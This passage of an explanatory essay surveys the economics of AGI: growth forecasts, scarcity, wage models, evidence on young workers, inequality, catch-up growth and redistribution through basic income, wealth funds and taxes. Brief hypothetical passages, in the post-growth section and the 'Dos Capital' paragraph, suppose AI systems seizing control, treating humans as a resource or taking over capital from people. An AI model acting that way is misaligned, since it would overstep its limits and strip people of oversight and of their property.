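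*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most informative recent forecasts. It surveyed economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The typical economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Most official and private forecasts are closer to 2 percent or lower.

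Karger and colleagues also asked people to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median growth forecasts were still modest.

| Group | Growth per year in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth per year in 2045–2049, given rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
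| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

By the economists' estimates, rapid AI progress would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That would be valuable, but the economy has grown by about that much since 2016, and growth of that size would not end scarcity. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent for annual growth.

O'Neill and colleagues say economists and AI researchers disagree because most economists do not expect AGI, but the survey suggests that this is only part of the reason. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but even when told to assume it, they did not forecast explosive growth. They expected adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, and worried about shortages of energy and chips. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement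 mainly to bottlenecks. But some economists may have underestimated how strange the rapid scenario is, since AI that surpasses people at most physical tasks could build power stations and chip factories, and install itself in offices.

AI companies consider much higher growth rates. Anthropic's economists modelled three scenarios for the American economy to 2030, according to Mathrubhumi. The extreme one, which is not a prediction, has annual growth of 15 percent. For comparison, China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year during its boom, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had.

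So far, measured growth looks more like the economists' forecasts. In the five years to 2025, the American economy grew by 2.4 percent a year and total factor productivity by about 1 percent. Growth can look faster in quarterly figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but output per hour was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier. In March 2026, Karger and colleagues judged that AI's effect on the whole economy was still hard to separate from ordinary ups and downs.

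These numbers are good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by the start of 2026, but much weaker evidence about what AGI would do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only once machines can do the last few tasks, so decades of ordinary growth could come before a sudden acceleration.

### Goods that would stay scarce

Even if output rose 100-fold, people would still compete for some things, most clearly land. Robots could build taller blocks of flats and faster trains, which would make more places convenient to live in, but they could not make more of central Paris. If everyone's income rose tenfold, a family could offer ten times as much for a house by the sea, but so could everyone else who wanted it. Much of the gain would go to people who already owned the land.

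Minerals are less of a problem than they seem. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. After inflation, the prices of all five fell, because people found new deposits and cheaper substitutes. Simon would have lost in some other decades, but AGI could make new deposits and substitutes easier to find. With cheap energy and robots, companies could also recycle more and mine poorer ores. New mines would still take years to open, so a sudden rise in demand could cause shortages even if the Earth had plenty of metal left.

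The supply of human attention can't grow much, because everyone has only 24 hours in a day. AI could save people time and give everyone a patient tutor. But it couldn't give a popular singer time to meet every fan, or let a parent be in two places at once. People may also keep paying extra for a meal or a performance because a person made it.

Even if AGI made everyone richer, some goods would stay scarce because their value depends on other people not having them. A yacht, for example, would not impress anyone if everyone owned one. The economist Fred Hirsch called these "positional goods" in 1976 and compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes had similarly distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from needs that they satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He thought growth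 could meet the first kind within about a century, but that the second might be insatiable.

A clean environment is scarce for another reason. The atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before the climate becomes dangerous, but anyone who isn't charged for polluting can treat it as free. Cheap clean energy and machines that remove carbon from the air would help, but someone would still have to pay for the removal, and faster growth could add more carbon than the machines remove.

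### The post-growth critique

O'Neill and colleagues think the pursuit of growth makes AGI dangerous. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a larger economy. They argue that companies competing for profit have reasons to neglect safety, and that AI developed for an economy devoted to endless growth may pursue growth at people's expense. A superintelligent system with that goal might treat humans as a resource.

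O'Neill and colleagues also expect a growth explosion to damage the environment, even if AI made production far more efficient. Efficiency makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them, which cancels some or all of the resource savings. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons observed it in 1865 in Britain, where better steam engines had led people to burn more coal. O'Neill and colleagues note that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits scientists have proposed for pressures such as climate change and species loss.

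Research on AI has mostly neglected such effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 environmental studies, of which 82 percent presented AI's impact as positive. Only 11 percent looked at wider effects such as rebound, and 53 percent of those were positive. This suggests that the overall optimism is partly a result of studying narrow uses, though it does not show that the wider effects are harmful.

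As a remedy, O'Neill and colleagues propose "satisficing", or getting enough of several things without maximising any of them. Governments would cap the use of energy and materials, and developers would favour AI tools over systems that act on their own.

A defender of growth could reply that nobody has to give an AI system the goal of raising GDP. An AI system running a company might pursue profit too ruthlessly, but one told to guarantee that everyone always has enough might also seize control to do so. Choosing a modest goal does not solve the technical problem of getting a system to pursue it as intended. Ending the pursuit of growth would not end the race to build AGI either, because governments also want it for military reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons out of fear of each other, despite having very different economic systems.

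The defender could add that growth doesn't have to mean using more materials, because a better medicine or film also counts as growth. Britain has cut the greenhouse gas emissions within its borders by about half since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than two-thirds. Part of that cut came from importing goods that Britain used to make. No country has shown that it could limit its use of resources while growing by 30 percent a year, so the critics have a stronger case against explosive growth than against growth in general. But a government could adopt their resource caps without giving up on growth, by limiting emissions and mining and letting the economy grow within those limits. The caps would have to cover most of the world, or companies would move their data centres and factories to countries that had no caps.

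## Would human work lose its value?

Models of explosive growth assume machines do the work people do now, which could make people economically obsolete. Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, and wages have risen enormously. Whether AGI would break this pattern depends mainly on which tasks would be left for people and how scarce the machines would be.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

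The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. When software takes over the invoices, bookkeepers have fewer tasks to compete for, and this displacement effect pushes their wages down. But bookkeeping also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have more to spend on other things. This productivity effect raises demand for the tasks people still do. Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, as with many self-service checkouts, because it displaces them without making anyone much richer.

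Technology can also create new tasks. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which separates jobs at existing firms from jobs at firms that start later, argues that job losses show up before new jobs do.

This history is weak evidence about AGI, because people got the new jobs by being better at them than machines were. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define a goal, write a draft, read the result and decide whether to try again. People could do all of this long before chatbots existed. An AI system with the same abilities could take the new job as soon as the job existed.

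### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that AI takes over more and more demanding ones. In their simulations, tasks are hard to substitute for one another. As long as people are scarce compared with machines, their equation for output works out as:

output = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

Here m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. The table starts with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks, workers receiving 66 percent of income and the wage set at 100.

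| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the same number of machines | Wage with twice as many machines |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If the number of machines stays the same, wages collapse well before machines can do everything, because people crowd into the few tasks that are left. Total output rises 31 percent over the same range. As long as some tasks still need people, adding machines raises wages, so wages depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation. At 80 percent automation, doubling the number of machines turns a 56 percent fall in wages into a 19 percent rise. At full automation, extra machines don't change wages, because a worker is worth exactly as much as one machine.

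Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race. They based the dates for full automation on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
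| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

After wages collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, they stay flat while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earned a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises what a worker can produce even after machines can do every task.

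### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is less gloomy about wages. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that, with enough of it, AGI can do any work, including physical work through robots. Some work, such as producing food and energy or doing science, is essential to growth. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is "supplementary", meaning that it is valuable but the economy could keep growing without more of it.

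An essential task that only people did would be a weak link, and its value would rise until it was worth using computers for it. Machines therefore end up doing all the essential work, though people may still work alongside them. From then on, pay has a ceiling:

highest wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If the computing needed for an hour of an accountant's work costs $8, no employer will pay an accountant more than $8 an hour. But an accountant is still worth hiring at that wage, because hiring one frees $8 of computing for other uses. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the computing to replace them would cost, or employers would automate those jobs too.

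Pay would then depend on how hard a job is for a machine rather than on how long it takes a person to learn. A plumber might earn more than a mathematician. If better software cut the computing needed for accounting alone by 90%, accountants' maximum pay would also fall by about 90%. If it did the same for every job, each unit of computing would produce ten times as much, and maximum pay would not change.

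Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they could produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, they would work outside the zone only if their work was worth at least as much outside it, so AGI can't push average wages below their old level.

The argument fails if the zone needs anything scarce besides people. Today's workers use machines, buildings and land that mostly belong to someone else, and those in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for these. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, a machine earns its owner about three times as much after full automation as before, so workers in the zone could not afford to rent as many. This is largely why wages can fall in their model but not in Restrepo's. Restrepo accepts that other scarce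 resources undermine his argument, but thinks the harm would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Even if total wages held up, many people could lose income. Restrepo expects a gradual transition, with total wages rising throughout, if computing power is the main limit. If the limit is instead how quickly developers work out how to automate each task, wages could jump up or down. When machines take over the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, those workers have nowhere else to use their skill, and their pay drops at once.

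The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, tends to zero in Restrepo's model because computing power keeps growing and the workforce doesn't. In the long run:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

If the world has exactly enough computing power to replace all workers, workers get at most half of all income. If it has 100 times that much, they get at most 1 percent, even if their wages have not fallen.

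The world's computers could match the computing power of 8 billion human brains in 12 to 17 years if their capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for running AI models. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and, based on figures from 2023, about 10^21 for all the world's computers. By those numbers, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so they would have to become 80,000 to 8 million times as powerful to match everyone's. AI would get there much sooner if it needed far less computing than a brain does for the same work.

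### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people would always have something to sell. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even if its neighbour is better at producing everything, as long as each specialises in the goods it can make by giving up the least of other goods. The same reasoning applies to trade between people and AI.

Suppose an AI system can do $200 worth of research or prepare four sets of accounts in an hour, while a person can do $1 worth of research or prepare one set. If computing power is limited and research can use all of it, each set of accounts the AI prepares costs $50 in lost research. A company would gain by paying a person up to $50 an hour to do the accounts instead.

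Now suppose companies can rent as many extra AI systems as they want for $2 an hour. Preparing accounts no longer takes computing away from research, and each set of accounts costs 50 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in accounts, but nobody will pay them more than 50 cents an hour.

Comparative advantage means that people would have something to trade, but they might not earn enough to live on. People often cite horses as a warning. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1918 and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did the work for less than the animals cost to keep. A wage of fifty cents might buy a lot if machines made food and housing extremely cheap, but land could keep both expensive. Computing power will always be limited, and a shortage of chips could protect wages for the first few years after AGI.

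### Human service, law and slow adoption

Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a person, but Restrepo doubts that this preference is strong enough to matter. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and equals the best human therapists, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He is probably right about medical care, since few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child. But his model assumes that enough computing can always replace a human worker. If some customers specifically want a human waiter or singer, computing can't replace those workers, and their pay could rise as customers get richer. Nobody knows how many people such jobs could employ.

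Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society chooses to reserve for people, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing after machines could do everything. Slowing automation throughout the economy would also keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what full automation would make possible. Pressure to stop reserving jobs for people would build if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones.

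*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people would be missed, because someone has to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for mistakes. AGI could presumably check results as well as a person can, so checking is unlikely to keep human work valuable. Liability is harder to hand over to AI because courts can't fine or imprison a machine. But a person who accepts liability needs assets to lose, so this role would mainly benefit people who are already wealthy.

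Physical work may last longer than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's model so that physical tasks are harder to automate, and finds that labour's share of income can stay above zero if people keep doing some of those tasks. Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground. That difficulty would protect workers only until robots became cheap and capable.

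Slow adoption also gives workers more time. When AI first becomes able to do a task, there aren't yet enough computers to do it on a large scale, so people keep doing it. In Korinek and Suh's model, their wages then fall as companies add computing power, until machines have taken over the task completely. Companies also have to reorganise around new software. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*.

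### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most closely watched evidence of displacement. The researchers used American payroll records from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could do their tasks and divided them into fifths. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025.

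Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, since they were leaving or losing exposed jobs less often than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's model Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than practical knowledge picked up on the job.

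They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and several of their results are reasons for caution. In a simpler comparison of the most and least exposed fifths, the gap among young workers is 18 percent, but it shrinks to 9 percent after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, since AI is best at what universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percent in the ADP data but only 2 percent in a large government survey, an estimate compatible with no gap.

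The main rival explanation is remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested the two factors separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

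The timing also favours remote work as an explanation for the decline. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work reduced their 18 percent gap only to 15 percent. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect the two studies disagree because they use different data. Both AI and remote work could be contributing to the decline, and neither study shows how much is due to each.

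If AI were shutting many graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should be rising compared with other people's. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used official American survey data for June to August 2026 to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant relative increase in unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This is good evidence against a sudden crisis, but it can't rule out subtler harm, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed.

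European results are also mixed. Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 14 percent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Total employment in those occupations grew 1.8 percent. The EU agency Eurofound, which looked at occupations where people actually use AI, found that hiring had slowed about equally for younger and older workers.

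Surveys of firms have found little effect of AI on employment so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. *Generative AI*, a study of French firms by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found no significant difference in total employment between firms reporting intensive AI use and other firms, although permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Managers may not notice or report every job their firms chose not to advertise, but they would be unlikely to miss mass replacement.

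All this evidence concerns AI that does only some of the tasks in a job, so little can be inferred from it about AGI. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so healthy employment in 2026 would be expected whether or not a collapse is coming. A shortage of junior jobs doesn't prove that one is coming, since software that never gets beyond routine work could also cause it. Falling pay among experienced workers would be a clearer warning if AI could do all their tasks, because that is when pay drops suddenly in Restrepo's model. In the ADP data to June 2026, base pay had followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, though the data exclude bonuses and company shares.

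## Would AGI narrow or widen inequality?

AGI could make nearly everyone richer and still widen the gaps between them. Research on AI so far leans towards expecting both. A review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues included 768 studies of AI and human well-being. Of the studies that dealt with income, 55 percent were positive about AI's effect, while 57 percent of those on inequality were negative. More than half of the 768 studies were conceptual, so these percentages mostly reflect what researchers expect.

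### Cheap expertise

Rich people already have good doctors, lawyers and tutors. An AI system that gave equally good advice for almost nothing would make the biggest difference to people who now have nobody to ask. The Nairobi clinics that made fewer errors with an AI assistant are an early example. In Nigeria in 2024, World Bank researchers randomly assigned some secondary-school pupils to six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. Those pupils later scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than pupils who had no sessions, which is a large gain for an education programme. But we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the extra lessons.

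AI might also narrow the gaps between workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. On average, agents who had it solved 14 percent more problems per hour. Novices and the least skilled improved by 34 percent, while the best agents hardly improved. The researchers think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the others.

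Most later tests had similar results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group and found that the quality of work rose by 43 percent among those who had started below average and by 17 percent among the rest. The exception is a study in Kenya, in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues offered 640 small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp. The mentor made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well did about 15 percent better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners may have asked for help with harder problems, and even free advice is of little use to people who can't judge it or can't afford to act on it.

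This levelling also depends on AI remaining an assistant. A tool that brings a novice up to an expert's standard removes the reason to pay the expert more. If the tool later handles the whole conversation, the company needs neither worker, and the savings go to its owners and customers.

### Twenty percent growth in poor countries

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the economies of developing countries grow by 20 percent a year after powerful AI arrives, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He points out that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century after their planners got a few big choices right, such as promoting exports. AI advisers might do as well or better. Mobile phones spread through Africa without help from charities, and other inventions could too. Ridding a country of malaria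 would also make its workers more productive. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei says such growth would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. If the 20 percent is annual growth per person, the region would reach only about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400, close to China's level, in ten. If it is growth in total output, population growth of roughly 2.5 percent a year would keep the ten-year figure below $10,000. He also says much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, but at market exchange rates a country would have to start at about $12,000 per person to do that in ten years. India would reach about $17,000 in that time.

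Amodei is less confident about this than about curing diseases, because economies depend on human choices that intelligence can't simply work around. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other, and governments may not want an AI system's advice. He also worries that automation will make it harder for countries to industrialise. This weakens his best precedent, East Asia, which grew largely by selling goods made with cheap labour.

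### Owning the machines

When people earn less from work, their incomes depend more on what they own. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AGI would stop this from happening. Robots that need no workers would keep earning for their owners however many there were, and adding more would no longer raise wages, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

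Ownership is far more unequal than pay. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well above 0.9, since the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of household-held shares and the poorer half own 1 percent. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half owns, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building or running AI. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

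If the rich earned higher returns, the gap would never settle:

ratio of two fortunes after t years = starting ratio × ((1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂))^t

Here g₁ and g₂ are the yearly growth rates of the larger and the smaller fortune. If the larger grows by 15 percent a year and the smaller by 12, the ratio doubles about every 26 years. Trammell and Patel expect such a difference because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, and small investors can't buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) found a milder version of the effect in a model of ordinary automation. In that model, automation widened inequality by raising the return on wealth as well as by changing wages.

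A few companies also dominate the supply of AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. These companies may not keep most of the gains from AI. Railway companies captured only a small part of the wealth that railways created, and the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. Rivals can often match a new AI model within months, which pushes its price down. Chip factories and power stations take longer to copy, and land can't be copied at all, so their owners may do better than the companies that train the models.

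### The economists' replies

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent. But Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that it would reach 100 percent only under extreme assumptions. People stop adding machines when the next one would earn less than:

required return = yearly loss of value + reward savers want for waiting

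AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because newer hardware is better. If savers also want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price a year, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level, and capital would then stop growing faster than wages.

This is a good argument that the labour share won't fall to zero, but it is much less reassuring about inequality. If the share fell from 60 percent to 20 or 30 percent, most income would go to people who own capital.

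The commentator thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, disputes the premises instead. If AI systems were better than people at everything, including investment, they might control the capital themselves, and human property rights might not survive. If people stayed in control, thezvi thinks inequality would be tolerable, because a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort and it would hardly matter that somebody else owned a galaxy. He makes an exception for wealth that buys political power, which is a large exception because the tax depends on voters being able to impose it on the people who would pay.

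### Countries left behind

In the nineteenth century the industrial countries grew much richer than the rest of the world, which historians call the Great Divergence. *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the United Nations Development Programme, argues that AI could cause another. AI reached 1.2 billion users within three years. Nearly 70 percent of them were in developing countries, but so are most of the world's people. In some rich economies two in three people already use AI, compared with about 5 percent in many of the poorest.

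Schellekens (2025), the programme's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, distinguishes between a country's ability to gain from AI and its vulnerability to AI's harms. Countries with reliable electricity, internet access and skilled workers will gain sooner, while countries that can't afford retraining or benefits will suffer more when jobs disappear. In Asia and the Pacific, one in four city dwellers and fewer than one in five rural people can use basic spreadsheet functions. An AI system that understands speech could make that skill unnecessary, but people would still need electricity and an internet connection to use it.

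AGI might also remove the main way poor countries catch up. Companies have moved clothing factories to Bangladesh and call centres to the Philippines because people there work for less. If machines can do the same work more cheaply at home, companies have no reason to move. Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to slow or stop, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Minerals and oil would help only a few countries, since natural resources account for about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

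Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from a large American philanthropic funder, puts a number on the delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Malawi will therefore automate later:

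delay in years = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the poor country than in the rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country lags by about ten years. A country ten years behind another has an income about 18 percent lower if both grow at 2 percent a year, but less than a fifth of the leader's income if both grow at 18 percent, because 1.18^10 is about 5.2.

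In Coefficient Giving's main scenario, after 25 years, incomes in developing countries outside China are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, though still much higher than today. The scenario assumes that robots can do most physical work and that full automation brings 18 percent growth, the rate from Korinek and Suh's model. Coefficient Giving concedes that if AI automates mainly office work, poor countries could specialise in making goods by hand. The delay would also let people in Lilongwe keep their jobs for longer, a benefit not included in the income figures.

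### Tripled output, halved wages

Suppose AGI triples a country's output per person from $85,000, roughly the American level, to $255,000, while the share of income going to workers falls from 60 to 10 percent.

| Per person | Before AGI | After AGI | After AGI, with a transfer of 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | $51,000 | $25,500 | $25,500 |
| Transfer | $0 | $0 | $25,500 |
| Labour income plus transfer | $51,000 | $25,500 | $51,000 |
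| Capital income after paying for the transfer | $34,000 | $229,500 | $204,000 |

Average labour income halves, but redistributing a tenth of output would make up the loss. A tax of about 11 percent on capital income would pay for that and still leave the owners of capital with six times as much as before. American governments already collect about a quarter of the country's output in taxes, so the amount is feasible. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to shift taxes from wages to capital against the wishes of people who received nine-tenths of all income, at a time when governments might no longer need their citizens' work.

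The result depends on how much the economy grows:

transfer needed, as a share of output = old labour share / growth in output − new labour share

If output tripled while labour's share of it fell from 60 to 10 percent, restoring workers' former income would take a transfer of 60/3 − 10, or 10 percent of output. If output only doubled, the transfer would be 20 percent. If output rose by just a quarter, it would be 38 percent, which would be hard for any government to collect. So the worst case for workers is AI that replaces them without making the economy much larger. Giving workers 60 percent of the larger economy, rather than just their former income, would take half of all output.

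The result also changes if the gains go to another country. Suppose a poorer country produces $10,000 per person, with a labour share of 60 percent. Foreign AI systems take over the work it used to export, so its output falls to $8,000 per person and its labour share to 30 percent. Labour income drops from $6,000 to $2,400 per person. To replace the lost $3,600, the government would need 45 percent of the country's remaining output, or 64 percent of its capital income, and foreigners may own some of that capital.

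The rich country could easily pay instead. If it had 340 million people and the poorer country had a billion, making up the loss would cost about 4 percent of the rich country's output. But rich countries now give only about 0.3 percent of their income in official aid, and people in the poorer country can't vote in the rich country's elections.

### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. The research organisation OpenResearch ran one of the largest American tests of unconditional cash, partly funded by Sam Altman. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In the first results, published in 2024, those on $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and had about $1,500 a year less income, not counting the payments. They felt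 less stressed at first, but the difference had faded by the second year.

The fall in work would matter little if machines did most of the work. The fading mental-health benefit is more worrying, because it suggests that money alone does not keep people happier. The trial can't show what would happen if the payments were permanent, or if jobs were scarce for everyone. In a longer trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised some villagers about 75 cents a day for 12 years. Early results showed no overall fall in work, and many people moved from wage labour into their own small businesses.

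Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's present output. In the tripled economy, a tenth of output would give every person, including children, $25,500 a year. Amodei suspects that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer, and thinks nobody has yet described the rest well.

### Public wealth funds

A government can also give people a share of the capital. Alaska has invested part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend is popular, but the governor halved it in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and Alaskans have argued about its size ever since.

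Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year, and uses the money for public services instead of dividends. At that rate, a fund would need $850,000 per person to pay everyone $25,500 a year. If AGI raised the sustainable spending rate to 10 percent, $255,000 per person would be enough.

Both funds began with oil revenue that the state could claim. A government without such revenue would have to buy its shares or take them as a tax. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it already gives Norwegians a claim on foreign AI profits. A similar fund could protect other countries whose workers lose out to foreign AI, but the poorest countries have the least money to build one.

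### Taxing capital or computing

Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital that rises with wealth, and heavier taxes on large inheritances. Albrecht replies that taxing capital would hurt workers for as long as they still earned wages. Savers who want a certain return will stop investing unless machines earn enough to cover the tax:

return needed before tax = return savers want / (1 − tax rate)

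If savers want a 5 percent return and the tax takes half of what a machine earns, the machine has to earn 10 percent. Machines that would earn between 5 and 10 percent don't get built, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because people could still spend their money instead of investing it. This argument against the tax is strong while wages are most people's main income, but it weakens as labour's share of income falls, because a transfer paid from the tax could then be worth more to people than the wages they lose.

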